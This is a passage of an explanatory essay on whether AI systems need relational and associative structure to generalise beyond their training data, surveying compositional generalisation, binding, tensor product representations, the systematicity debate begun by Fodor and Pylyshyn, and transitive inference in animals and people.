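# Whether AI needs relational and associative structure in its representations to generalise beyond its training data

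## What the question asks

In machine learning, generalisation is a system's performance on inputs that were not in its training data. The classical mathematical theories assume that these inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, as when a model trained on an archive of photographs is tested on more photographs of the same sort. Out-of-distribution generalisation, where the new inputs come from a different distribution, is harder. The classical theories barely cover it and generally offer no guarantees for it, as Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*. People generalise this way every day, which cognitive scientists attribute partly to how human concepts are connected. People know which things go together, which are alike, and how they relate to one another. Researchers have disputed since the 1980s whether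 AI systems also need such structure, and whether they can learn it from raw data or must get it from their designers.

### The cat and the person

A vision model's training photographs may often show a cat on a person but never a person on a cat. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) use this pair of scenes in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* to introduce compositional generalisation, a form of out-of-distribution generalisation in which a model handles new combinations of familiar parts. A person on a cat is a new combination for this model, but its training data included plenty of cats, people and things lying on other things.

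The example contains two tasks. The first is to recognise the person even when the person is in an odd place. Uselis and colleagues study whether the query "a photo of a person" still works on the rare scene. They describe a scene as a list of concept values, and they acknowledge that such a list leaves out how objects relate in space. The second task is to tell the two scenes apart. Both contain one cat and one person, so a list of their contents is the same for both, and only a record of the relation distinguishes them. A model could recognise every cat and person and still fail to represent who is lying on whom.

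A representation is the vector of internal activations, often thousands of numbers long, by which a network encodes an input. The vector has to preserve whatever the task requires, and the network must learn this encoding from a small sample of the inputs it will eventually face, a difficulty that *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) discusses at length. Engineers often get an answer from the representation with a linear readout, a classifier that scores each candidate answer by a weighted sum of the vector's entries. For a representation *z* and a candidate answer *j*, the score is *w*<sub>j</sub> · *z* + *b*<sub>j</sub>, and the classifier picks the answer with the highest score. In CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, the weights for "cat" are the vector that the text half of the model produces for a phrase such as "a photo of a cat". Researchers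 also fit linear readouts, called linear probes, to a finished network to find out what information its representations hold. The restriction to weighted sums matters because a powerful enough readout could memorise an answer for every vector, and almost any network would then seem to generalise.

### Attributes, associations and relations

Comparative psychologists, who study how animals learn, distinguish perceptual, associative and relational concepts. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* (Stabinger, Peer and colleagues, 2021) applied this distinction to neural networks. A perceptual concept groups things that look alike, as most trees do. An associative concept groups things that are linked to the same event or outcome, even if they look nothing alike, such as the written word "tree", a drawing of a tree and a tree. A relational concept, such as "same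 as" or "stronger than", applies only to two or more things together. A cup, for example, can be larger only in comparison with something else. Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues (2008) add relations between relations, which make up analogies.

Associative and relational structure in a network correspond to associative and relational concepts. Perceptual concepts correspond less closely to attribute structure, in which each property has its own separable part of the representation, because a network can sort cats from dogs by overall resemblance without separating colour, size and shape. In the simplest form of attribute structure, the parts add up, so the vector for a red square is a vector for red plus a vector for square. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) calls such a representation linearly factored. It is appealing because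 a colour and a shape that never occurred together in training still get a sensible vector, with no further learning.

Associative structure consists of links and similarities between items that go together or lead to the same outcome. Stabinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which such links carried over to pairs that pigeons had not been trained on. The pigeons first learned to pick a large circle on seeing either red or a vertical line, and a small circle on seeing either green or a horizontal line. They then learned a new response to the colours alone: blue for red, white for green. When shown the lines again with blue and white as the choices, they tended to pick blue for the vertical line and white for the horizontal one. Associations can also mislead. Conklin notes that vision models have trouble identifying a horse on anything other than grass, because most horses in the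 training photographs stand in pastures. Similarly, in the example of the cat and the person, every association between cats, laps and people favours the answer that the cat is on top.

Researchers often represent similarity and association as a concept space, in which concepts are points or regions and distance stands for dissimilarity. "Cat" is near "dog" and far from "truck". However well a network arranges this space, the arrangement does not distinguish a cat on top of a dog from a dog on top of a cat, since both scenes involve the same points.

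Telling apart two situations that contain the same items in different roles takes relational structure, an encoding of how items stand to one another that holds whatever the items are. It also takes binding, which records which item fills which role, or which attribute belongs to which item. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) show in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* why attribute structure alone is not enough. If the representation of a sentence is the sum of its word vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same representation, because addition ignores order. No readout from that representation, linear or otherwise, can then tell the two sentences apart.

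One remedy is the tensor product representation, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. It pairs each item (a "filler") with a role, then adds up the pairs. Let cat be (1, 0) and person (0, 1), and let top be (1, 0) and bottom (0, 1). Multiplying each entry of the item by each entry of the role gives a two-by-two table, with a row for each item entry and a column for each role entry. The cat on top puts a 1 in the upper left cell, and the person at the bottom puts a 1 in the lower right. In the reversed scene the 1s fall in the other two corners, so the two scenes have different encodings. Both are built from the same four vectors, so a person on top has an encoding even if no training image ever showed one. A cruder remedy is to learn a separate vector for each pairing, such as "cat on top" or "person at the bottom". This would also distinguish the scenes, but a network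 that had never seen a person on top would have no vector for it.

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of binding. It describes a scene by two lists, one of the features present and one of the objects present, where an object is a particular combination of features. The binding information in a representation *Z* is *I*(*O*; *Z*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O* | *Z*), which is how much knowing *Z* reduces uncertainty about the object list *O*. For example, *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) uses a pair of scenes: a red square with a blue circle, and a blue square with a red circle. If the two are equally likely, the object list carries one bit of uncertainty and the feature list none, since both scenes contain red, blue, square and circle. A representation that merely sums the features therefore gives no information about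 which scene it is.

Huang and colleagues measured binding in Vision Transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and keep a vector for each patch plus one summary vector for the whole. The summary vector held less than half of the binding information, while the full set of patch vectors held nearly all of it. So whether a network is found to have the structure can depend on which vectors one reads and how one reads them. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) argues that a single embedding can hold both separate concepts and bound objects, and that matching images to text goes wrong because the rule combining concepts into objects is too complex. The survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) reports that some vision-language models accept a picture of a man standing beside a horse as "a man riding a horse".

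### Inductive bias

More than one solution always fits the training data. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two learners who are told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid. One guesses that "3,4 -> 5" is also valid because it continues the number line, and the other guesses "3,4 -> 3" because its characters match the original. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. It can come from the architecture, the training procedure or earlier training. The "no free lunch" theorem implies that, averaged over all possible distributions and without prior knowledge, no learner generalises better than any other. Some bias is therefore unavoidable, which is common ground. The open question is whether the bias has to favour relations and associations in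 particular, and where it has to come from.

### What can change between training and use

Sometimes only the input statistics change, so the pixels differ but the objects and relations stay the same. Stabinger and colleagues cite a network for MRI scans that generalised much worse when the tissue contrast differed from that in its training set. Relational structure has no obvious role in such failures, so they are weak evidence that a network lacks it.

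The example of the cat and the person involves new combinations of known parts. All possible combinations of attribute values form a combination grid, and training data cover only some of its cells. The grid grows fast with the number of attributes, reaching ten billion cells for ten attributes with ten values each. Uselis and colleagues found in 2025 that even LAION-400M, a public collection of some 400 million captioned images, rarely or never contains plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" or "melted apple".

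A test may also use longer or larger instances than the training data did. A speaker who can say "She knows that it's raining" can also say "He believes that she knows that it's raining", and could keep extending the sentence. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (Ejaz and Bareinboim, 2026) is about world models, which are internal models that a system can use to predict the effects of actions or of changes in its environment. In its traffic example, at most one signal controlled each car in every scene so far. Two rules then fit the data equally well: a car brakes if any controlling signal shows "walk" to pedestrians, or it brakes if an odd number of them do. For a car controlled by two signals, both showing "walk", with no pedestrian crossing, Ejaz and Bareinboim calculate that one rule gives an 80% chance of braking and the other 20%. A learner cannot tell which rule is right from one-signal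 scenes, however many it sees. They prove that the problem is general, and that it persists even for a learner that already has the relations in each scene. Relational structure may therefore be necessary and still not be enough.

Finally, the rules or relations themselves may be new. Recombining parts learned in training may not give the answer, and the system has to work out the rule from the few examples it is given, perhaps by adapting one from elsewhere.

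These categories overlap. An image of a horse on a beach is both an unusual set of pixels and a new combination of animal and background. The categories also don't match the usual types of test. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) divides work on language into compositional, structural, cross-task, cross-language, cross-domain and robustness tests, and a single cross-domain test can mix unfamiliar vocabulary with unfamiliar rules.

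### Four readings of "needed"

The strictest reading is that AI can generalise beyond its training data only if designers build relational and associative structure into it. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) argue for a milder position in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*. They favour architectures that compute over entities and the relations between them, but leave training to determine what those entities and relations encode. A single ordinary network that generalised well to new relational combinations would refute the strict reading but not the milder one.

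On a second reading, any network that generalises must have acquired the structure in its weights, whatever its design. McCoy and colleagues replaced the encodings of several ordinary networks with an equation built from fillers and roles, and the networks' behaviour hardly changed. This is evidence against the need to build the structure in, but it does not show that the structure was necessary, since some other network might generalise without it. Showing necessity requires a proof, such as the one Uselis and colleagues give with their cat-and-person figure, which concerns attribute structure and linear readouts.

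It may also be enough for the system to write the structure out as text, notes or code while it solves the task. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) investigates vision-language models that point to objects by writing text, an approach inspired by human vision. People who must judge an image at a glance also attach features to the wrong objects, and they avoid this by attending to objects one at a time. If pointing works for models, a representation computed in one pass need not bind all features to their objects at once. Success with this method would be weak evidence about what the weights contain, although something in them must produce useful notes.

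The weakest reading of the question is that structure only reduces the number of examples a model needs. Uselis and colleagues (2025) prove that, with linearly factored representations, two observed combinations per attribute value are enough for perfect generalisation. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 of the 100 possible combinations. More generally, Battaglia and colleagues say that an inductive bias often trades flexibility for needing fewer examples, and that a badly matched one does harm.

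Evidence for one reading of the question often doesn't support another. Suppose a network with built-in relations beats a plain one after both train on a thousand scenes. That result supports the claim that built-in relations reduce the training data a network needs. It supports the claim that designers must build relations in, but only if the plain network still fails after training on far more, and far more varied, scenes. If the plain network catches up, it may have learned the structure its designers left out, and test scores can't show whether it did.

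Researchers disagree about whether scale and raw data are enough for generalisation. In support, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that plain feedforward networks came to handle unseen combinations as the networks and the number of training tasks grew. On the other side, Uselis and colleagues found in 2025 that enlarging the training set without adding new values or combinations failed to improve performance on unseen ones. The results conflict less than the positions do, because Redhardt and colleagues also found that the training tasks must cover the space of tasks well enough. The doubt about scale is much older, and it began as an argument about people, who can hardly understand "dogs chase cats" without also understanding "cats chase dogs".

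## The argument from human thought

The best-known version of that argument dates from 1988, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the movement that modelled the mind with neural networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Human thought is systematic: whoever can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
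2. If thoughts have parts, as sentences do, systematicity is what one would expect, because the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different places.
3. If thoughts have no parts, the two abilities have nothing to do with each other, and there should be people who have only one of them.
4. There are no such people, so thoughts have parts. The mind is therefore not a connectionist network, although a network of neurons may implement it.

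This claim is about people. It supports a conclusion about AI only if anything that generalises as well as people do must also represent things as people do, and Fodor and Pylyshyn did not argue for that assumption.

### Thoughts with parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn explain what they mean by parts with two toy machines that infer A from "A and B". One writes expressions on a tape and follows a single rule, writing P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears. The other is a network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". On the tape, the expression "A and B" contains the expression "A", and the same rule applies to "C and D" and to much longer expressions of that form. In the network, "A and B" is a label that the designer wrote next to a node. The node has no part that stands for A, and it would excite its neighbour in the same way under any other label. To infer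 C from "C and D", the network needs another node and another connection.

The expressions on the tape have constituent structure. Their parts are themselves representations, and the meaning of the whole depends on what the parts mean and how they fit together. Fodor had proposed in the 1970s that people think in a "language of thought", which means that mental representations have this structure and mental processes respond to it. Participants in the debate call such systems "classical".

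A person who learned a language by memorising a phrase book would resemble the network. She might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. No native speaker is in that position. People learn vocabulary piecemeal, and can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer", but they do not learn to form sentences that way.

Older arguments for constituent structure relied on productivity, the ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. Connectionists could resist these arguments because nobody understands sentences of unlimited length, and most people fail to understand even a short one such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved." The argument from systematicity avoids this objection because it concerns only short, ordinary thoughts.

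Connectionists proposed representing a thought as a set of features instead of a single node, so that "John loves Mary" becomes John-agent, loves and Mary-patient. Fodor and Pylyshyn object that "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" then has exactly the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Finer features, such as John-as-agent-of-loving-Mary, would separate the two, but a system would need about as many features as there are sentences. John-agent is also no more related to John-patient than to "has a handle", so a system could easily have one and lack the other. This last objection matters most for generalisation. It applies equally to a network that learns a separate vector for "cat on top", because what it learned doesn't help when a person is on top.

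### How systematic are people?

Phillips and Halford point out in *Systematicity* that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought systematicity too obvious to need data. It is less obvious for reasoning than for language. "If p then q" and "not q" together imply "not p". Van Gelder and Niklasson objected in 1994 that most people draw this inference when the sentences concern familiar matters, but do much worse when the sentences are abstract. A mind that relied only on form should do equally well on both. Phillips and Halford answer that familiarity and sensitivity to form may both affect reasoning. They cite an experiment that used nonsense strings and shapes to remove the effect of familiarity, and people still transferred a structure to new materials.

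Fodor and Pylyshyn concede some exceptions. For example, knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean doesn't help someone understand "kicked the bucket". They also extend their claim to animals. They say it would be strange if one could teach an animal to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but never the reverse, and they offer little more than a bet that such gaps are rare.

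The argument requires only that people are systematic about simple relational thoughts, such as who loves whom, and none of this undermines that claim. But it does help a standard connectionist reply, which Millière (2024) describes in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science In the Age of Deep Learning*. The reply is that human thought is less regular than classicists assume, and that nobody should expect networks to be more systematic than people.

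### Do parts guarantee systematicity?

A machine can have representations with parts and still not be systematic. For example, a tape machine could have one list of names for lovers and another for the loved, with John only on the first and Mary only on the second. Its expressions have parts, and its rules respond to them, yet it can write "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". To rule this out, Fodor and Pylyshyn assume that both names belong to one category, the noun phrase, which can stand on either side of the verb. English does work this way, and they cite evidence from the psychologist Steven Pinker that children never go through a stage of treating subjects and objects as different kinds of phrase. So parts alone do not explain systematicity. The explanation also needs a grammar with general categories, which a classical machine could lack.

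Some philosophers who side with Fodor accept much of the criticism. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* defends the language of thought but concedes that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument for it fails. Hadley argues that some connectionist systems must be systematic in any sense in which classical systems must be.

Phillips and Halford offer a stronger version of the argument, because theirs concerns how much a system has to learn. A learner that connects two events by association must learn the link from A to B and the link from B to A separately, so it can know one without the other. A learner that stores a relation *R*(A, B) gets both directions at once. If people were never found to know only one direction, that would be evidence that they store relations. This supports the weakest reading of "needed", that structure reduces the number of examples a system must learn from. It does not show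 that an associative learner can never catch up, since one that has met every pair in both directions would behave just as systematically.

### Variables and analogies

The psychologist Gary Marcus made a related argument about variables, the placeholders in rules such as "for any *x*, the answer is *x*". Suppose a learner has to repeat binary numbers, answering 0110 to 0110 and 1000 to 1000. All the training numbers are even, so they end in 0. A person who then sees 0111 answers 0111. A simple network with a separate output unit for each digit will probably answer 0110. The correct last output was 0 throughout training, and the last input was also always 0, so training never changed the connections from that input. Marcus concluded that people have rules over variables, which apply to any value, and that networks of this sort do not.

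The network's answer does fit its training data, though. "Copy the first three digits and finish with 0" accounts for the examples as well as "copy everything" does, and people choose the latter because of their inductive bias. A network could have the same bias without anything that looks like a variable. If it used the same connections for every digit position, learning to copy the first three digits would also teach it to copy the fourth. So the example shows that the learner must treat the positions alike, but not that it must have explicit rules.

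Infants seem to have such a bias. Forbus, Liang and Rabkina (2017), in *Representation and Computation in Cognitive Models*, cite work by Marcus and colleagues in which seven-month-olds picked up a grammar-like pattern from 16 examples, hearing each one three times. A model that learned by analogy needed no more examples than the infants, while connectionist models of the time needed orders of magnitude more.

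Dedre Gentner, another psychologist, made relations central to analogy. Her structure-mapping theory of 1983 explains an analogy as an alignment between two structured descriptions. In the old comparison of an atom to the solar system, the description of the solar system includes attributes (the sun is hot and yellow), relations (the sun attracts the planets, and the planets go round the sun) and a relation between relations (the attraction causes the going round). The alignment depends on matching relations. The nucleus attracts the electrons, so the nucleus is paired with the sun and the electrons with the planets. Each item gets only one partner, and the sun's heat and colour are ignored because they match nothing. Relations linked to one another, for example by cause and effect, count for more than isolated matches. Relations in the description of the solar system that are missing from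 that of the atom become guesses about the atom, such as the idea that attraction keeps the electrons going round. Such guesses may be wrong, and this one partly is, because electrons do not orbit as planets do, but nobody would have arrived at it from how atoms look or what usually goes with them.

Forbus and colleagues list a good deal of evidence for the theory, including the finding that people are quicker to notice that two things differ when the things are very different, but quicker to name a difference when they are alike. This makes sense if people find a difference by lining up the parts that correspond. If they compared lists of features instead, we would expect them to name a difference more quickly for very different things, which offer more differences to name.

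Forbus and colleagues argue that relational descriptions are necessary for explaining human cognition, because analogy and similarity are central to it and structure-mapping explains both by means of such descriptions. But the evidence shows only that relational descriptions can account for the data. To show that they are necessary, Forbus and colleagues must also rule out the alternatives, and they try to do so by arguing that distributed representations, which encode things as sets of numbers, are insufficient. Part of their case is that deep learning needs far more data than people do. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, had trained on more than 30 million games. That is a fair point about learning, but it does not show what a set of numbers can represent. Moreover, they define symbolic representations as structured descriptions that include relations and their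 bindings, and a suitable distributed representation might meet that definition.

### The language of thought revived

The language of thought went out of fashion as neural networks improved, but Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum argue in *The Best Game in Town* that the case for it has grown stronger since the 1970s. Unlike Fodor, they mostly leave systematicity aside and rely on experiments in perception, infant and animal cognition, and social psychology. They also drop his claim that nothing else could explain thought. They say the mind may contain images, maps, associations and something like deep neural networks as well, and they ask only whether a language of thought is among its formats.

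They describe such a language by six properties, most of which can be seen in an ordinary sentence:

- It has discrete constituents, so one can delete "square" from "pink square object" and leave "pink" untouched, which is impossible in a picture of a pink square.
- Roles are independent of what fills them: John is the same John whether he loves or is loved, and the role of lover is the same whoever has it.
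- It applies predicates to arguments, as in "John smokes", and the result can be true or false.
- It has logical operators such as "not" and "or".
- Its representations are available for automatic inference, without help from natural language.
- It can represent something abstract, such as a bottle of no particular shape.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues predict that the six properties cluster, so that finding some of them in a mental process makes the others more likely, but they do not require a representation to have all six. This is a better hypothesis than "thoughts have structure" because experiments can provide evidence against it. But it is less useful for working out what AI must have, because if human minds use several formats, evidence that they use this one does not show which of their abilities depend on it.

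### Keeping track of who loves whom

The most developed connectionist reply is the tensor product representation. Smolensky (1990) writes in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* that the work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The example below leaves out the verb, which would need its own role. Let John be (1, 0) and Mary (0, 1), and let the agent role (the one who loves) be (1, 0) and the patient role (the one who is loved) be (0, 1).

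Adding the two people's vectors gives (1, 1) whoever loves whom. Adding the two-by-two tables of person-role products, as for the cat and the person, gives a different result for each sentence, and one can read the roles back from it. To find the agent, one multiplies each row of the sum by the agent vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products in that row.

| Sentence | Sum of the people | Sum of the person-role products | Reading out the agent | Reading out the patient |
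|---|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | (1, 1) | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0), John | (0, 1), Mary |
| Mary loves John | (1, 1) | rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (0, 1), Mary | (1, 0), John |

In general, if fillers *f*<sub>i</sub> occupy roles *r*<sub>i</sub>, the representation is *s* = Σ *f*<sub>i</sub> ⊗ *r*<sub>i</sub>, where ⊗ stands for the table of products. Smolensky proves that one can recover every filler exactly if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Each role then has an "unbinding" vector *u*<sub>i</sub> whose dot product is 1 with that role and 0 with every other role, so *s* · *u*<sub>i</sub> = *f*<sub>i</sub>.

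The roles in the example are at right angles, so they serve as their own unbinding vectors. If the patient role were instead (0.6, 0.8), it would overlap with the agent role. "John loves Mary" would become the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and reading with the agent vector would give (1, 0.6), which is John plus 0.6 times Mary. Reading with (1, −0.75) would give (1, 0), which is John alone. Smolensky calls the unwanted part "intrusion" and shows that, for roles of equal length, its size equals the cosine of the angle between them. Exact recovery requires independent roles, and *n* independent roles require at least *n* units.

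The objection about Bill and Sally still applies to the simplest version. If "John loves Mary" and "Bill hates Sally" share one pair of roles and their tables are added together, the total is the same as for "John loves Sally" and "Bill hates Mary". Smolensky describes the equivalent problem for pairs of letters. His remedy is to use richer roles, such as "immediately to the left of *b*", and to build them out of products. Because these roles are built from parts, they do not multiply the basic vocabulary as Fodor and Pylyshyn feared.

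This largely answers the claim that vectors cannot have structure. However, the theorem is about a code Smolensky designed by hand. It does not imply that an ordinary network will learn the code, or that the rest of the network will use the vector for Mary as agent well if the training data included her only as patient.

### Concepts as places in a space

Another tradition begins with similarity. The psychologist Roger Shepard developed multidimensional scaling, a method that places things in a space so that the distances between them match people's judgments of how alike they are. Applied to ratings of pairs of colours, it recovered the colour wheel. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors later proposed that concepts are regions of such spaces, and that natural concepts are convex, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. On this view, someone who knows that two shades are red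 can conclude that every shade between them is red, including shades they have never seen.

Distance between concepts explains a good deal of everyday generalisation, provided the space is the right one. Fodor and Pylyshyn remark that almost any theory of the mind implies some measure of this distance, and that the hard part is getting the measure right. But even the right measure does not record who loves whom, or whether the cat or the person is on top.

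In *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (2024), Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues argued that vectors can provide both similarity and structure. Some relations are already present in the geometry. In word2vec, a model that learns word vectors from text, the step from "car" to "cars" is nearly the same as the step from "apple" to "apples", so "apple" plus "cars" minus "car" lands near "apples". The plural of a word stays the same across situations. For relations that change, such as who loves whom, Piantadosi and colleagues turn to vector symbolic architectures, which are close relatives of tensor products.

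In one such scheme, each item is a long random vector, and the system binds two items by multiplying their vectors entry by entry, which gives a vector with the same number of entries. Multiplying the vector for Virginia by the vector for George Washington records that Washington was born in Virginia. The system can then add the product for Texas and Lyndon Johnson to the same vector. Dividing the total by the vector for Johnson gives the vector for Texas plus some noise. The noise doesn't resemble the vector for any item, because long random vectors are almost always nearly at right angles to each other.

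Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge that binding works best when vectors are at right angles, whereas in a concept space "cat" has to be close to "dog". Smolensky's scheme avoids part of this problem, because finding out who fills a role only requires the roles to be well separated, and the fillers can be as similar as one likes. But if a cat fills one role and a dog fills another, their similarity means that the dog's role gets mixed into the answer when the system looks up the cat's. A system that generalises by similarity and also tracks relations therefore has to balance the two or, as Piantadosi and colleagues suggest, use different versions of its vectors for different tasks.

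### Rival or implementation?

Classicists reply that a network cannot explain human thought if its vectors do not record structure, and that if they do, the network is a classical system running on unusual hardware and connectionism has added nothing to the theory of the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could implement a symbol machine. According to *On being systematically connectionist*, no major classicist had conceded in print by 1994 that connectionists had explained systematicity in a non-classical way.

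Smolensky rejects both options. He thinks the information in a network often has a useful symbolic description, but the network processes it by satisfying many soft constraints in parallel rather than by applying rules one at a time. He says a network that merely implemented a symbolic system would be as brittle as the original.

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) replied in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* that Smolensky's solution does not work, and Fodor (1997) maintained that view in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*. They argued that the vectors do not really contain their constituents. Anyone who writes "John loves Mary" on a tape has also written "John". By contrast, in the worked example, John is a pair of numbers and the sentence is a table of four, and getting John back takes a calculation. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues similarly object that tensor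 products do not preserve the identity of the original elements, and so lose the independence of roles and fillers.

This objection seems weak as far as generalisation is concerned. The calculation that recovers John is a weighted sum, which the next layer of a network computes anyway, so John's role can affect everything the network does afterwards. Whether he was "there" all along matters much more to a theory of what thoughts are than to whether a system can handle a new sentence. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, had already observed that connectionists do use structured representations, so the existence of structure cannot be the main point of disagreement.

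Piantadosi and colleagues go further and say that their view does not conflict with symbolic theories. They compare vectors to fractions on a computer that has no built-in way to represent them. A programmer can store *a*/*b* as the pair (*a*, *b*) and add fractions with the rule (*a*, *b*) + (*c*, *d*) = (*ad* + *cb*, *bd*). The pair is a fraction only because of how the operations use it. In the same way, a vector could be a symbol because of how a network uses it.

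Still, the two sides predict different things. If a network implements a symbolic system exactly, it should handle roles the same way whoever or whatever fills them. If the symbolic description is only an approximation, the network should do worse with unusual fillers. Millière reads the research on language models as evidence for the approximate kind, in which roles and fillers are partly independent. He warns that stretching "language of thought" to cover such cases would make the hypothesis trivial. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, draws a similar line between two kinds of computation. In a content-specific computation, a system learns what to do with each sort of input, and what it learns about one sort helps little with others. In a non-content-specific computation, it treats all inputs in the same way, as when it compares a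 new situation with every stored one by a single measure of similarity. Learned responses are fast but take a lot of training, whereas general operations can use a single new example but are more demanding to run. Shea argues that human concepts take part in both kinds of computation.

### From people to machines

Even if Fodor and Pylyshyn are right about people, it does not follow that every system that generalises well needs constituent structure, because other mechanisms might produce the same ability. Fodor and Pylyshyn agree that a connectionist can build a network that draws an inference in all its forms. They object that a connectionist could equally build one with gaps, and that nothing in the theory explains why minds turn out one way and not the other. Their objection is about what an architecture guarantees, whereas someone building an AI system needs to know what training produces.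 Training may reliably lead to systematic behaviour in an architecture that does not guarantee it.

People also have to learn from much less data than machines do. A child who hears a few million words a year cannot rely on having already heard most combinations, and may need structure for that reason. A system trained on trillions of words may have encountered nearly all of them. That does not help with combinations missing from its data, but it makes the speed of human learning weak evidence about what machines need.

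Arguments from AI to human thought also depend on how closely the two resemble each other. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) argues from the success of deep learning that gradual, error-driven learning can go much further than critics such as Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed. He makes his conclusion about human learning conditional on AI being a good model of it, and allows that deep learning's successes depend on architectures far richer than anything the early associationists imagined. An argument from people to AI needs a similar condition, which Fodor and Pylyshyn's successors rarely state.

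Any person or machine that can answer who loves whom must carry that information in some form. To answer correctly when Mary is the lover, after encountering her only as the beloved, it must also apply what it learned about her in one role to the other. Constituent structure and tensor products both allow this. Evidence about human thought cannot settle whether every system that does this must have one of these forms, because that is a mathematical question. The evidence can show how people and animals do it, and whether they are as systematic as Fodor and Pylyshyn expected.

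## Evidence from human, animal and brain experiments

Experimenters can test systematicity by teaching a subject some relations and then asking about others. They have most often used a task called transitive inference. A child who knows that Alice is taller than Betty and Betty is taller than Carol should be able to say that Alice is taller than Carol. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought that children could not do this before about age seven. Bryant and Trabasso suspected that younger children had merely forgotten the premises, according to the review *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*, so they trained children thoroughly on rods of different lengths. Children as young as four then passed, according to another review, *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*.

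Bryant and Trabasso also used five items instead of three. With three, A always wins in training and C always loses, so a child could pick A over C without relating them through B. With five, the child learns A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, and the crucial test is B against D, which each win one training pair and lose another.

*Reward associations do not explain transitive inference performance in monkeys* (Jensen, Alkan and colleagues, 2019) reports that every vertebrate species tested has shown transitive inference. Paper wasps have shown it too. Either the ability to reason from stored relations is very widespread, or the task is easier than it looks.

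### One number per item

Subjects may choose between B and D by recalling that B beats C and C beats D, and chaining the two together. *Asymmetric reinforcement learning facilitates human inference of transitive relations* contrasts such memory-based accounts with the possibility that subjects learn a value for each item and pick the item with the higher value. Chaining takes more steps for B and E than for B and D, so it should be slower and less accurate for pairs further apart in the order. People and animals do better on these pairs, as one would expect if they compare values.

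A learner can acquire these values by training only on neighbouring pairs. Suppose it counts a pair as learned when the winner's value is 1 higher than the loser's. Values of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 for A to E satisfy all four training pairs, and so do 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. The squares of the first set add up to 30, and those of the second add up to 10, the smallest possible total. Many learning methods favour small weights, so they arrive at the second set. B then beats D by 1 − (−1) = 2, although the learner has stored nothing about that pair.

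Any set of values with the right gaps would give the same answer, so the preference for small values matters only once the learner can also memorise pairs. Such a learner could fit the training data with a separate entry for each pair and leave every item's value at zero, but it would then have no basis for choosing between B and D. Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024), in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, proved that the preference for small weights prevents this, as long as the learner's fixed representation does not consist entirely of pairs.

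Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, write the learner's output for items *j* and *k* as *r*<sub>j</sub> − *r*<sub>k</sub> + *t*<sub>jk</sub>, where *r* is an item's value and *t* is the entry for a particular pair. If the learner fits the training pairs exactly, it chooses the values and entries that minimise 2/(1 − α) · Σ*r*² + 1/α · Σ*t*². The number α, the conjunctivity factor, measures how far the representation mixes the two items together. It is 0 if each item has its own separate part and 1 if every pair has an unrelated code. Because the penalty is on squares, dividing the work between values and pair entries is cheaper than leaving it all to the entries. Their formula gives these values for five items:

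| Representation | A | B | C | D | E | B minus D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items only (α = 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Some mixing (α = 0.15) | 1.08 | 0.46 | 0 | −0.46 | −1.08 | 0.92 |
| Pairs only (α = 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle row shows roughly the values that a simple network with one hidden layer would have. The network still chooses B over D. Its values are further apart at the ends of the list, with a gap of 0.62 between A and B but only 0.46 between B and C. Similarly, people and animals do better on pairs that include an end item.

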